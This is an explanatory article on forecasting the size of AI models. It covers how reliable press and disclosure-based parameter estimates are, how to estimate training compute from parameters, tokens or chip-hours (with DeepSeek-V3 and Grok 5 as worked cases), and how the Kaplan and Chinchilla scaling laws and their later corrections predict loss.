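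Press estimates can look better supported than they are when several outlets repeat them. *ByteDance targets mega AI model that could match Mythos scale, FT reports* (Palyekar, Reuters, 7 August 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that "industry estimates" put Anthropic's Mythos 5 at about 8 trillion parameters and Fable 5 at about 5 trillion. The Reuters article doesn't say who made the estimates or how. In September 虎嗅网 repeated the Mythos 5 figure, crediting the same newspaper. Someone searching for the model's size would therefore find 8 trillion in at least two languages, though these reports all trace back to one unexplained estimate. The Chinese article also repeated a rumor that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has around 10 trillion parameters, which it attributed only to the online community.

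The missing method matters especially for forecasting because the figure may not be independent evidence. If the estimators inferred Mythos 5's size from its performance, using their figure to show that larger models perform better would be circular. If they inferred it from the model's price and speed, a forecaster who has already taken those into account would be counting the same evidence twice.

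The reports on ByteDance's own model are better supported. According to 虎嗅网, the Chinese outlet LatePost reported on 6 August that the company was discussing a model with more than 5 trillion parameters. A day later the *Financial Times*, citing people with knowledge of the matter, reported that ByteDance was already pretraining one with as many as 10 trillion. Both reports describe a very large model but differ on how far the work had got, which suggests that the two outlets relied at least partly on different sources. Until ByteDance confirms a figure, 5 to 10 trillion is a reasonable range, with some probability left for a smaller model because companies often scale back ambitious plans.

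### Statements with legal consequences

Altman risked little by being wrong at an informal meetup. In the United States, a company or executive who makes a materially false statement to investors, even on social media, can face a lawsuit or action by the Securities and Exchange Commission. After Musk posted in 2018 that he had secured funding to take Tesla private, he and Tesla each paid $20 million to settle the Commission's case.

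Legal liability makes false statements about present facts less likely, but it is a much weaker reason to trust statements about plans. US law protects many statements about the future if the company labels them as such and warns investors what could go wrong. Alibaba's shares trade in New York, and this protection is meant for statements like its chief executive's plan for a model with 5 to 10 trillion parameters. Investors would probably struggle to sue if the company built a smaller model.

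Securities filings report capital spending, research costs and large commitments to buy chips or cloud services for a whole company rather than for individual models. No US securities rule specifically requires a company to disclose a model's parameter count or training compute. A company that spends billions on data centres may use them for several models, other products and paying customers, so even a reliable spending total gives only a loose upper limit on what went into one model.

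The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, and the European Commission issued a template for it in July 2025. Developers state which types of data they used and roughly how much of each. For text, they choose one of three bands: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion.

These bands are too wide to help much in estimating scale. GPT-3's training data and the distinct text implied by the GPT-4 leak both fall in the middle band, although the GPT-4 figure is many times larger. If repeated text counts, GPT-4 moves to the top band, which would also include any new model trained on several times as much data.

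The summary is more useful for modalities, because it separates text, images, audio and video, though a developer can still train on images without offering image input at launch. Timing is a bigger limitation. A developer has to publish the summary only when it puts the model on the EU market, when anyone with access can test the model itself. The Act also requires developers to record the parameter count and training compute in technical documentation, which they give to regulators on request but don't have to publish.

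Since January 2026, California's training-data law, AB 2013, has required developers to post a high-level summary of the datasets behind a generative AI system before making it available to the public. The summary must include the number of data points and describe their types. The number can be a general range and doesn't have to be in tokens, so a data point might be a sentence, a web page or a photograph. The law doesn't require developers to disclose parameter counts or compute.

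The summaries that both laws require for a current model can still help forecast its successor. For instance, if a developer's summary lists a large amount of video, the successor is more likely to accept video input, even if the current product accepts only text and images.

### When a company gives no figure

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published with the model in March 2023, omitted the parameter count, hardware, training compute and details of the dataset. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons. It did disclose in the report that the model accepts images and text and produces text, so a company that withholds information about scale may still be open about modalities.

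TechSpot's *Size doesn't matter for AI models, says OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* said that OpenAI had probably withheld the parameter count because size no longer defined its models. That fits Altman's dislike of the parameter race, but a company might also hide a large number so that rivals don't learn what worked. The leaked total, ten times GPT-3's, suggests that size still mattered a good deal to OpenAI. Nobody could have ruled out a model smaller than GPT-3, or one far larger, from the omission alone.

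The value of an omission as evidence depends on what the developer normally discloses. OpenAI had published GPT-3's size, so withholding GPT-4's was at least a change of policy, though it didn't indicate whether the model was large or small. The company has now withheld its flagship models' sizes for more than three years. It would presumably do so whether a new model was large or small, so another omission would provide almost no evidence.

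虎嗅网 notes that DeepSeek, by contrast, reported 671 billion total and 37 billion active parameters for its V3 model in December 2024, along with 2.788 million hours of chip time and a training cost of about $5.6 million. It published both parameter counts for V4-Pro too. If DeepSeek released its next large model with a total but no active count, a forecaster would have reason to ask why. The model might activate more parameters than the company wants to advertise, but DeepSeek might equally have decided to stop giving competitors details of its design.

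The date of a statement also affects how much an omission reveals about the inputs a model accepts. Companies like to advertise new abilities, so if a detailed launch announcement lists text and images but not audio, the model probably doesn't accept audio yet. The same omission from an interview a year earlier would mean very little, because the interviewer may not have asked about audio, or the company may not have decided whether to support it.

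### Combining conflicting statements

Forecasters can combine statements of different reliability by giving each one a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the statement would be if a claim were true than if it were false. They then multiply their starting odds on the claim by each ratio. The calculation below illustrates the method with invented ratios for the claim that GPT-4 would accept images.

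Suppose the forecaster starts with a 50% probability that GPT-4 will accept images, or odds of 1 to 1. Altman's text-only remark counts against image input, but it is old and reached the public through notes that attendees disputed. The forecaster judges the remark three times as likely if GPT-4 is text-only as if it accepts images. The odds of image input become 1 to 3, or 25%. If Altman had said the same thing on the record a week before the release, the forecaster should have used a far higher ratio.

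A much more recent statement came from Andreas Braun, chief technology officer of Microsoft Germany. On 9 March 2023 he told a business audience that Microsoft would introduce GPT-4 the following week and that "there we will have multimodal models", meaning models that handle more than one type of data, such as videos. Hahn (2023) reported the remark in *GPT-4 is coming next week* for the German news outlet Heise, which had attended the event. Microsoft was OpenAI's close partner and main investor, so Braun could plausibly have known about the release, and the week he named was close enough that readers would soon know whether he was right.

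There was also reason to doubt the statement, because Braun was promoting Microsoft's AI services and mentioned the release only in passing. The Decoder pointed out that he had used the plural, "models", so he might have meant several systems linked together. He might also have been thinking of Kosmos-1, a multimodal model of Microsoft's own that it had just released. Taking all this into account, the forecaster judges the statement ten times as likely if GPT-4 would accept images as if it wouldn't. The odds of 1 to 3 become 10 to 3, a probability of 10/13, or about 77%.

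| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds for image input | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | none | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Altman's text-only remark, September 2021 | 3 to 1 against | 1 to 3 | 25% |
| Braun's statement, March 2023 | 10 to 1 for | 10 to 3 | 77% |

The order of the two statements doesn't affect the result, but the ratios do. With a ratio of 5 for Braun's statement, the forecast would be about 63%, and with 20 it would be 87%. Forecasters should write down their ratios before the answer is known, because afterward they can easily choose ones that make their forecasts look better.

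Multiplying the ratios also assumes that one speaker's error doesn't make the other's more likely. Further articles quoting Braun would get a ratio of 1 and leave the forecast unchanged. A spokesperson for Microsoft Germany declined to comment on his statement. That response should also get a ratio close to 1, because the company would probably have declined whether or not he was right.

The forecaster would need a different ratio for each ability Braun might have meant. The Decoder warned that "videos" could mean input or output, and that generating video was still experimental and required a lot of computing power. His statement was therefore weaker evidence for video than for images. GPT-4 launched without video input or output.

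## Estimating training compute from announced facts

Once a forecaster has ranges for a model's parameters, tokens or chips, there are two ways to turn them into training compute. One counts the operations that the model needs. The other counts the operations that the chips could have carried out while they ran:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

training compute ≈ chips × time × peak speed per chip × utilization

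Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of AI models, explains both methods in *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*. In *Estimation*, its guide to the database, Epoch prefers the first method where possible, because the second usually requires a guess about utilization, the fraction of the chips' peak speed that the training run achieves.

### Where the 6 comes from

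The 6 is the number of operations that training performs on each weight for each token. To make its prediction, the model multiplies an input by the weight and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations. The training program then works backward from the error. It calculates how the error depends on the weight's input, which it needs for the layer before, and on the weight itself, which it needs to adjust the weight. Each of these calculations takes another multiplication and addition. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models for Earth observation, likewise counts 2n operations forward for a layer of n weights and 2n for each of the two backward calculations, or 6n in total.

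Adjusting the weights adds almost no compute, because the program does it only once per batch of tokens, and batches are large. For most of DeepSeek-V3's training, a batch held about 63 million tokens. For GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, the formula gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, close to the 3.1 × 10²³ usually quoted.

The formula fails when much of a model's computation involves no weights, or when some of its weights go unused. Attention, which lets a token draw on the tokens before it, is the main example of the first problem. According to *CWM* (2025), a paper on a code-writing model, attention adds 6 × sequence length × model width × layers to the operations for each token. A standard model without experts has about 12 × layers × width² weights, so attention increases the total by roughly the sequence length divided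 by 12 times the width, or 1.4% for GPT-3. The share is much larger in small models. *ForgeTrain* (2026) reports that attention takes 18.8% of all operations for a model with 0.5 billion parameters and sequences of 4,096 tokens.

Long sequences can make the error in a compute estimate large even for a big model. After pretraining V3 on sequences of about 4,000 tokens, DeepSeek trained it briefly on sequences of 32,000 and then 128,000 tokens. The batch sizes it reported imply that this stage used about 126 billion tokens, and it took 119,000 chip-hours. At the pretraining rate, the same number of tokens would have taken about 23,000 chip-hours.

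The input embedding is an example of weights that require no multiplication, because the model uses it only as a table to look up each token. In V3 it holds 0.93 billion weights, according to *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025), or about 2.5% of the active total.

Training programs also save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them when needed. The chips perform these extra operations, but the formula leaves them out. To account for the recalculation, *Better Models, Faster Training* (2026) counts the backward pass of attention as 2.5 times the forward pass instead of twice. The formula fits reinforcement learning even less well, because the model generates a great many tokens, at about two operations per active parameter for each, and the developer may then train on only some of them.

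### Checking both formulas on DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek disclosed enough about V3 for outsiders to use both formulas on it. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The first formula gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

DeepSeek also reported 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800s, which is 1.0 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds. Dividing the operations by the chip-seconds gives 327 trillion operations per second for each chip. The H800's peak is about 989 trillion in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in training, so the implied utilization is 33%. Epoch AI gives 30% to 50% as typical for large training runs, so the operation count is compatible with the reported chip-hours.

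More careful counting improves the match. The 2.788 million GPU hours include the long-sequence stage and 5,000 hours of post-training, but the 14.8 trillion tokens cover only pretraining, which took 2.664 million hours. The simple formula also leaves out attention. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the company, puts training compute at about 250 billion FLOP per token, whereas 6 × 37 billion gives 222 billion.

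V3's published dimensions account for nearly all of this gap. Its attention is unusually wide, with 61 layers of 128 heads, and each head uses 192 numbers to compare two tokens and 128 to combine them. With sequences of 4,096 tokens, attention adds 3 × 4,096 × 128 × (192 + 128) × 61, or about 31 billion operations per token. The factor is 3 rather than 6 because each token attends only to earlier ones, which halves the work. Subtracting about 6 billion for the embedding table brings the total to 247 billion.

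| Operations per token | Chip-hours | Implied speed per chip (trillion per second) | Share of BF16 peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 222 billion | 2.788 million | 327 | 33% |
| 222 billion | 2.664 million | 343 | 35% |
| 250 billion | 2.664 million | 386 | 39% |

Zhao and colleagues reported a speed of 385 trillion operations per second during V3's training, almost exactly the figure in the last row. All of these numbers come from DeepSeek, so the agreement shows only that they are consistent. The comparison would still expose a large mistake, such as using V3's 671 billion total parameters in the formula. That would give an implied speed of about 6,200 trillion operations per second, six times the chip's BF16 peak.

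Most developers don't disclose both sets of figures. A forecaster who had only the 2.788 million chip-hours would have had to assume a utilization, and assuming 30% to 50% gives 3.0 to 5.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Few published measurements could narrow that range. Epoch AI had utilization estimates for only 22 models when it studied the growth of training compute.

Choosing the wrong peak speed can cause a larger error. DeepSeek carried out much of V3's arithmetic in an 8-bit format, for which the H800's peak is about twice its 16-bit peak. Using the 8-bit peak with the same 30% to 50% utilization would give 6 to 10 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is too high by a factor of two to three. Nvidia's data sheets also list peaks that assume many of the weights are zero, but Epoch AI considers these relevant only to running a finished model.

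Even a reported utilization depends on how computation is counted. Zhao and colleagues gave both 38.94% and 43.73% for the same training run. The higher figure also includes attention to later tokens, which the model does not use.

### What 6 trillion parameters leave open

Elon Musk's figure of 6 trillion parameters for Grok 5 shows how little a parameter count fixes by itself. To use the first formula, a forecaster has to assume an active share and a number of tokens. The best guide is what developers have disclosed about open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect. DeepSeek gave both numbers for its two 2026 models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026):

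| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share | Training tokens | 6 × active × tokens (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 (2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| V4-Flash (2026) | 284 billion | 13 billion | 4.6% | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| V4-Pro (2026) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |

An active share of 3% is a reasonable lower assumption for Grok 5. V4-Pro is close to that, Kimi K3 is at 3.7%, and the forum post *Model Size Scaling in 2023-2031* assumes about the same share for future models. The true share could be lower, since DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash uses slightly less than 3% of its parameters when writing and about half that when reading. The upper assumption of 25% is much more of a guess. It is well above the share for any of these models and higher than the 15.6% in the GPT-4 leak, in case xAI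 uses sparsity less than its Chinese rivals do.

A training set of 15 trillion tokens is about the size DeepSeek used for V3, and 60 trillion is a little less than twice what it used for V4-Pro. The rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter seems unreliable for estimating this number. Applied to total parameters, it gives 13.4 trillion for V3 and 32 trillion for V4-Pro, both close to the actual figures, but only 5.7 trillion for V4-Flash, which DeepSeek trained on 32 trillion. The two close matches therefore look like luck. For a model with 6 trillion parameters, the rule would give 120 trillion tokens.

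These assumptions give the following training compute, in FLOP:

| Active share | 15 trillion tokens | 33 trillion tokens | 60 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% (180 billion) | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 6.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 10% (600 billion) | 5.4 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 2.2 × 10²⁶ |
| 25% (1.5 trillion) | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 3.0 × 10²⁶ | 5.4 × 10²⁶ |

The highest value is 33 times the lowest. The active share contributes a factor of about 8 and the tokens a factor of 4, so announcing the active count would narrow the range more than announcing the token count. The entries aren't equally likely. If xAI follows V4-Pro's proportions, the answer is near 3.6 × 10²⁵, and a forecaster would need a specific reason to assign much probability to the bottom row.

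A factor of 33 doesn't matter for some questions. Every entry in the table exceeds the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, so a forecaster who accepts the assumptions can be confident that the model would too. V4-Pro is a harder case, even though DeepSeek disclosed both inputs to the formula. The formula puts it 3% below the threshold, but leaves out compute for attention and post-training, which could push it over.

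### Clusters, power and money

When a company says nothing about a model, forecasters can look at its hardware, but the same cluster could support many different training runs, as 快科技's estimates for DeepSeek's 2-trillion-parameter model show. If about 60 billion of the parameters are active, training on 50 to 60 trillion tokens takes roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which 30,000 H100s at 35% utilization would finish in about three weeks. If all 2 trillion were active, the same chips would need two years. Both are consistent with the chip count, but few developers would plan a two-year run.

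A cluster's network capacity can also be misleading. DeepSeek designed the network it used for V3 to connect up to 16,384 chips, but Zhao and colleagues explained that policy and regulatory constraints limited the cluster to just over two thousand. An outsider who estimated the cluster's size from the network's design alone would have overestimated it eightfold.

A site's announced power capacity can be used to estimate how many chips it can run, and from that its training compute. To estimate a cluster's power draw, Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips by the power draw of each chip, by 1.82 for the rest of the server and by 1.08 for cooling and other losses. An H100 draws 700 watts, so each one needs nearly 1,400 watts in total. A 100-megawatt site could therefore run about 73,000 H100s, which at 35% utilization would perform about 2 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. This is only an upper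 limit for any one model, and it would be higher with newer chips.

Epoch AI has also started to estimate how much computing capacity the largest developers use, and *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five of them, including OpenAI and Google. The estimates separate research and development from inference. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that the capacity a company uses differs from what it owns, since some companies mostly rent. Like the spending totals in securities filings, these figures cover a whole company, not a single model.

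The cost of a training run depends on the price of a chip-hour, so it is less precise than it looks. DeepSeek's figure of $5.576 million for V3 is its 2.788 million chip-hours multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 per hour. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas to predict that V3 would take 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million chip-hours, 10% fewer hours than DeepSeek reported. It predicted a cost of $2.9 million, about half of DeepSeek's figure, mostly because it assumed cheaper chips.

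Reported costs also differ in which work they cover. DeepSeek's figure leaves out earlier research and trial runs, whereas a company's accounts combine them with the final run. To compare spending on final runs with spending on other research at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, Epoch AI had to convert estimated FLOP into dollars and match each period of spending to the models released a quarter later. If a newspaper reported that a model cost $1 billion, that money would buy 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP at V3's rate of about 6 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar. But if only a tenth of it went into the final run, the training compute would be 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

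### Price, speed and memory

A model's price is only loosely related to its active size, as DeepSeek's prices show. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* listed V4-Flash at $0.28 per million output tokens and V4-Pro at $3.48. V4-Pro costs about 12 times as much but has only 3.8 times the active parameters and 5.6 times the total parameters.

Comparisons between companies are less reliable, because their profit margins may differ too. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 cost $25 per million output tokens in the same list. If price were proportional to active parameters, scaling from V4-Pro would give Opus 4.7 about 350 billion active parameters, while scaling from V4-Flash would give it about 1.2 trillion.

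Output speed depends on the hardware as well as the model. Zhao and colleagues calculated that the same model, V3, could write at most 67 tokens per second on chips connected by an ordinary fast network and about 1,200 on Nvidia's closely linked GB200 system. Both figures are theoretical limits. Developers can also speed up a model by having it predict several tokens ahead and checking the predictions together. Fast output is still some evidence against a very large active parameter count, but slow output could be due to busy servers or an older network.

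The hardware used to serve a model provides a clue to its total parameters, because a group of closely linked chips has to hold the whole model in memory to run it efficiently. At one byte per parameter, a model with 6 trillion parameters takes up 6 terabytes. In *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, a running series of forum comments, Nesov used this kind of reasoning to guess that Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 had several trillion total parameters each. The estimate also depends on the precision of the stored weights. DeepSeek keeps most of V4's expert weights in a 4-bit format, which takes half a byte per weight, so the same memory can hold almost twice as many parameters. Even with a correct total, the forecaster still has to guess the active share and the number of training tokens, as in the table for 6 trillion parameters.

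An estimator can also infer a model's training compute from its benchmark scores, but only after release. Epoch AI fits curves to models with known training compute, then uses them to estimate how much compute a new model's scores would normally require. Epoch advises leaving such estimates out of any study of how compute relates to scores, because including them would be circular.

### Confidence labels and the closed models of 2026

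Epoch AI labels each entry in its database according to the 90% confidence interval around its compute estimate. The interval extends by a factor of 3 in either direction for "Confident" entries, 10 for "Likely" and 31 for "Speculative". An estimate is normally Confident when utilization is the only unknown. The entry for MedBERT, a small medical model, is only Likely because its developers didn't report the number format, which could change the estimate by a factor of 4. GPT-4 is Speculative because Epoch had to estimate both the training duration and the hardware from second-hand reports.

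The range for 6 trillion parameters would fit the middle label, since its ends are a factor of 5.8 from its geometric midpoint of 9.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But that label applies only if the forecaster gives at least 90% probability to the assumed ranges and is sure of the 6 trillion figure. Speculative would be a better label because the figure comes from a year-old plan from Musk.

For the leading closed models of 2026, outsiders mostly have estimates of this weaker kind. As of July 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, which xAI had released a year earlier, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It also estimated that compute for frontier language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Extending that trend from Grok 4 would put the largest run of mid-2026 at about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A company may well have trained a model that large without outsiders being able to confirm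 it. The trend is a poor guide to any one model, though. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* noted that OpenAI had already broken its own pattern of growth with GPT-5.

The Grok 4 estimate is close to the top of the range for Grok 5 at 6 trillion parameters. It would be odd for xAI to double the size of its model and train it with a thirtieth of the compute, as the lowest entry in the table would imply. Grok 5 may have a larger active share than recent Chinese models, or be trained on more tokens. A good part of Grok 4's compute may also have gone into reinforcement learning, which a calculation from pretraining tokens leaves out. Or the Grok 4 estimate could be too high. A forecaster who can't tell which explanation is right should at least move some probability toward the upper end of the range.

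## Predicting loss from compute, parameters and data

Two models trained with the same compute can have different losses, because one developer may use the compute for more parameters and another for more tokens. A forecaster therefore needs a scaling law that predicts loss from both quantities. OpenAI published the first widely used scaling laws in 2020, and DeepMind published a revised one in 2022. Developers who followed the 2020 laws built quite different models from those who followed the 2022 one.

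### Why the 2020 and 2022 laws gave different advice

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss fell as a power law, so that each doubling of scale multiplied it by a constant. For a model trained for as long as it keeps improving, on as much text as it can use, they found

loss = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

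where N is the number of parameters, leaving out the embedding tables. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 0.95. They found similar laws for data and for compute, with exponents of 0.095 and 0.050.

They also worked out how to divide a fixed compute budget between parameters and tokens. The best number of parameters grew as compute to the power 0.73, and the best number of tokens as compute to the power 0.27. A developer with ten times the compute should therefore train a model with 5.4 times the parameters on 1.9 times the tokens. Several developers built much larger models without adding much data. GPT-3 and DeepMind's Gopher have 175 billion and 280 billion parameters respectively, but both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

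Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and concluded that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion. Ten times the compute means about 3.2 times as many of each. They estimated that the best model for Gopher's compute budget would have only 40 to 70 billion parameters. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, and it beat Gopher on most benchmarks, including MMLU (67.6% to 60.0%).

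Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement to the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. Developers usually lower it gradually during a run. The OpenAI team had used the same long schedule for every run, so results taken early came from models whose learning rate was still high. This made short training look worse than it would have with a shorter schedule.

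Two later papers found that this explained little of the difference. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the 2020 result and then corrected one thing at a time. The exponent is the power of compute with which the best parameter count grows:

| Setup | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Reproduction of the 2020 method | 0.84 |
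| Counting the compute of the output layer | 0.71 |
| Shortening the warmup, when the learning rate rises from zero | 0.60 |
| Lowering the learning rate to suit each run's length | 0.57 |
| Tuning batch size and other settings for each model size, with no lowering of the learning rate | 0.50 |

The last row matches DeepMind's result without the change that DeepMind had thought essential. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute more of the gap between the OpenAI and DeepMind results to how the OpenAI team counted parameters. When they simulated DeepMind's law at the 2020 study's small model sizes and left out embeddings, the exponent was 0.74 to 0.78. Their simulated models went down to 790 parameters, where embeddings make up nearly the whole model. This may be why parameter counting explains more of the gap in their analysis than in Porian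 and colleagues' experiments.

In both accounts, the main errors were largest for small models, which made the slope of the fitted line wrong. Extending such a line to a model thousands of times larger carries that error into the forecast.

The 2020 laws also have no lower limit on loss, although Kaplan and colleagues noted that the curves must flatten eventually. This makes a large difference when extrapolating to much more compute. Suppose a developer's current model has a loss of 2.0 and the next one uses a hundred times the compute, divided well between parameters and data both times. The 2020 compute law multiplies the whole loss by 0.79, giving 1.59. If 1.82 of the loss is unavoidable, as a later estimate of DeepMind's constants implies, only the remaining 0.18 shrinks, and the new loss is 1.90.

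### The Chinchilla formula

DeepMind's law, usually called the Chinchilla formula, includes the unavoidable part as its first term:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, this time including embeddings, and D is the number of training tokens. Even a perfect predictor would have a loss of 1.69, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, nobody can know for certain which word follows "she lives in". The second term is the penalty for limited model size, and doubling N cuts it by 21%. The third is the penalty for limited training data, and doubling D cuts it by 18%.

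Gopher and Chinchilla used similar amounts of compute but have very different penalties:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Training compute, 6 × N × D (FLOP) | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Unavoidable loss | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Size penalty | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Data penalty | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

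Gopher's four times as many parameters save it only 0.03 nats, while Chinchilla's additional tokens save 0.09.

The same formula gives the best split of a compute budget between parameters and data. If α is the exponent on N and β the exponent on D, minimizing the loss with compute (6 × N × D) held fixed makes the best N grow as compute to the power β/(α + β). If the exponents are equal, the best N and the best D both grow as the square root of compute. The published exponents give a power of about 0.46 for N, close to the 0.50 and 0.49 that Hoffmann and colleagues found with two methods that didn't use the formula.

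### Different constants from the same data

The published constants turned out to be slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, didn't have DeepMind's data, so they recovered 240 of the training runs from a figure in the paper, reading each run's loss from the color of its dot. Fitting the same formula to these runs gave

loss = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

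"Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt" found that the confidence intervals DeepMind published for its scaling formula were far too narrow. DeepMind would have needed about 600,000 training runs to get intervals that tight. The published formula also implied that the best use of a given amount of compute is to train on about 70 tokens per parameter, though DeepMind had trained Chinchilla on 20. The constants re-estimated in the replication imply about 20.

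DeepMind's authors confirmed that their fitting program had stopped before finding the best values. Rounding did further damage. The paper's source files give the exponent on D as 0.2849, and printing it as 0.28 inflates the data penalty by about 13% for a typical run. Each set of constants gives slightly different losses for the two models:

| Constants | Gopher | Chinchilla | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
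| Published, rounded | 1.993 | 1.937 | 0.057 |
| Published, unrounded | 1.967 | 1.921 | 0.046 |
| Replication | 2.000 | 1.974 | 0.026 |

Each model's predicted loss changes by less than 0.04 nats when the replication's constants replace the rounded ones, because the replication's higher unavoidable loss offsets its smaller data penalty. But Chinchilla's predicted advantage over Gopher falls by more than half, and forecasters usually care about such differences between models.

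For larger models the two versions of the formula move further apart. The possible training runs for a Grok 5 with 6 trillion parameters ranged from 180 billion active parameters and 15 trillion tokens to 1.5 trillion active parameters and 60 trillion tokens. If the formula treats active parameters as the whole model, the predictions are:

| Constants | Smallest run | Largest run |
|---|---|---|
| Published, rounded | 1.83 | 1.78 |
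| Replication | 1.91 | 1.86 |

Switching between the published and replicated constants changes the predicted loss more than the 33-fold increase in compute from the smallest run to the largest does. The published constants predict a loss for the largest run that is below the minimum possible under the replicated constants.

A forecaster should use the replicated constants, unrounded, and keep to one set throughout. When converting loss into a benchmark score, the losses of the new model and the earlier models used for comparison have to come from the same formula. Otherwise, the new model's loss could appear to rise or fall by 0.08 nats from the change of formula alone. That is more than the predicted loss gap between Chinchilla and Gopher under any of the three sets of constants, and Chinchilla scored 7.6 points higher than Gopher on MMLU.

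The replicated constants are uncertain too. Besiroglu and colleagues give a standard error of 0.03 for the unavoidable loss, and they consider anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter compatible with their fit at 10²⁶ FLOP or more. The usual fitting method tries a grid of 4,500 starting points and keeps the best result. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) calls the grid's limits and spacing "entirely heuristic".

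The advice on splitting compute seems more robust than the loss predictions. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reran the original analysis with various changes and still supported DeepMind's advice. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a new formula and tests how well the Chinchilla form predicts loss. On one large collection of training runs, the Chinchilla form's error was 0.77 within the fitted range but 2.46 for the farthest extrapolation, where the new formula's error was only slightly lower, at 2.32. On a smaller selection from the same collection, the new formula did much better, with an error of 1.57 compared with 9.82 for the Chinchilla form. A better formula may help, but how much seems to depend on which runs the forecaster can fit it to.

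### Losses that can't be compared

All of these numbers apply to one kind of text, divided into tokens in one way. The tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, affects the loss per token because a longer token contains more to predict. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a loss of 0.5 nats per character. If one model's tokens average four characters and the other's average five, their losses are 2.0 and 2.5 nats per token.

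Dividing the total error by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens removes this problem. Hoffmann and colleagues did this when they compared Chinchilla's error with Gopher's, in bits per byte, on a public collection of texts. The error still depends on the kind of text. Computer code, for instance, is usually easier to predict than conversation.

Kaplan and colleagues warned that the large constants in their laws depend on the tokenizer and have no fundamental meaning. Their size law gives a loss of 1.60 for GPT-3's 175 billion parameters and unlimited data, while the Chinchilla formula never goes below 1.69, however large the model. Much of this conflict may come from the studies' different texts and tokenizers, so it would be a mistake to use a loss from one study to look up the matching compute in the other.

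The formula is safer for comparing models than for predicting one model's exact loss. Kaplan and colleagues found that switching to another kind of text raised the loss by a roughly constant amount, so a model that did better on one kind tended to do better on others. DeepMind repeated part of its analysis on a public web dataset and on code from GitHub, and found that the best parameter count grew as compute to the power 0.50 and 0.53 respectively, close to the original result. For an unreleased model whose data and tokenizer are secret, the formula's output is best treated as the loss the model would have had in DeepMind's setup, which is still useful for ranking it against earlier models.

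### Small models with long training, and mixtures of experts

Developers often train a model on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. This wastes some training compute, but the smaller model is cheaper to run. With Chinchilla's compute, a developer could train a model with 7 billion parameters on 14 trillion tokens. The replicated formula predicts a loss of 2.03 for this model and 1.97 for Chinchilla. A forecaster who knew only the compute and assumed the best split between parameters and data would predict too low a loss for the smaller model.

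Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, tested whether scaling laws still work for such models. They trained 104 models on up to 640 tokens per parameter. For each ratio, the loss above the unavoidable part fell at the same rate as compute grew, but from a different starting level:

loss = E + (a × M^η + b × M^−η) × C^−η

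Here M is the number of tokens per parameter, C is compute, E is the unavoidable loss, and a, b and η are fitted constants. They predicted the loss of a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 900 billion tokens, using runs with about a three-hundredth of its compute.

Their largest ratio of tokens to parameters is still well below that of some current models. DeepSeek trained V4-Flash on about 2,500 tokens per active parameter, though only 113 per total parameter.

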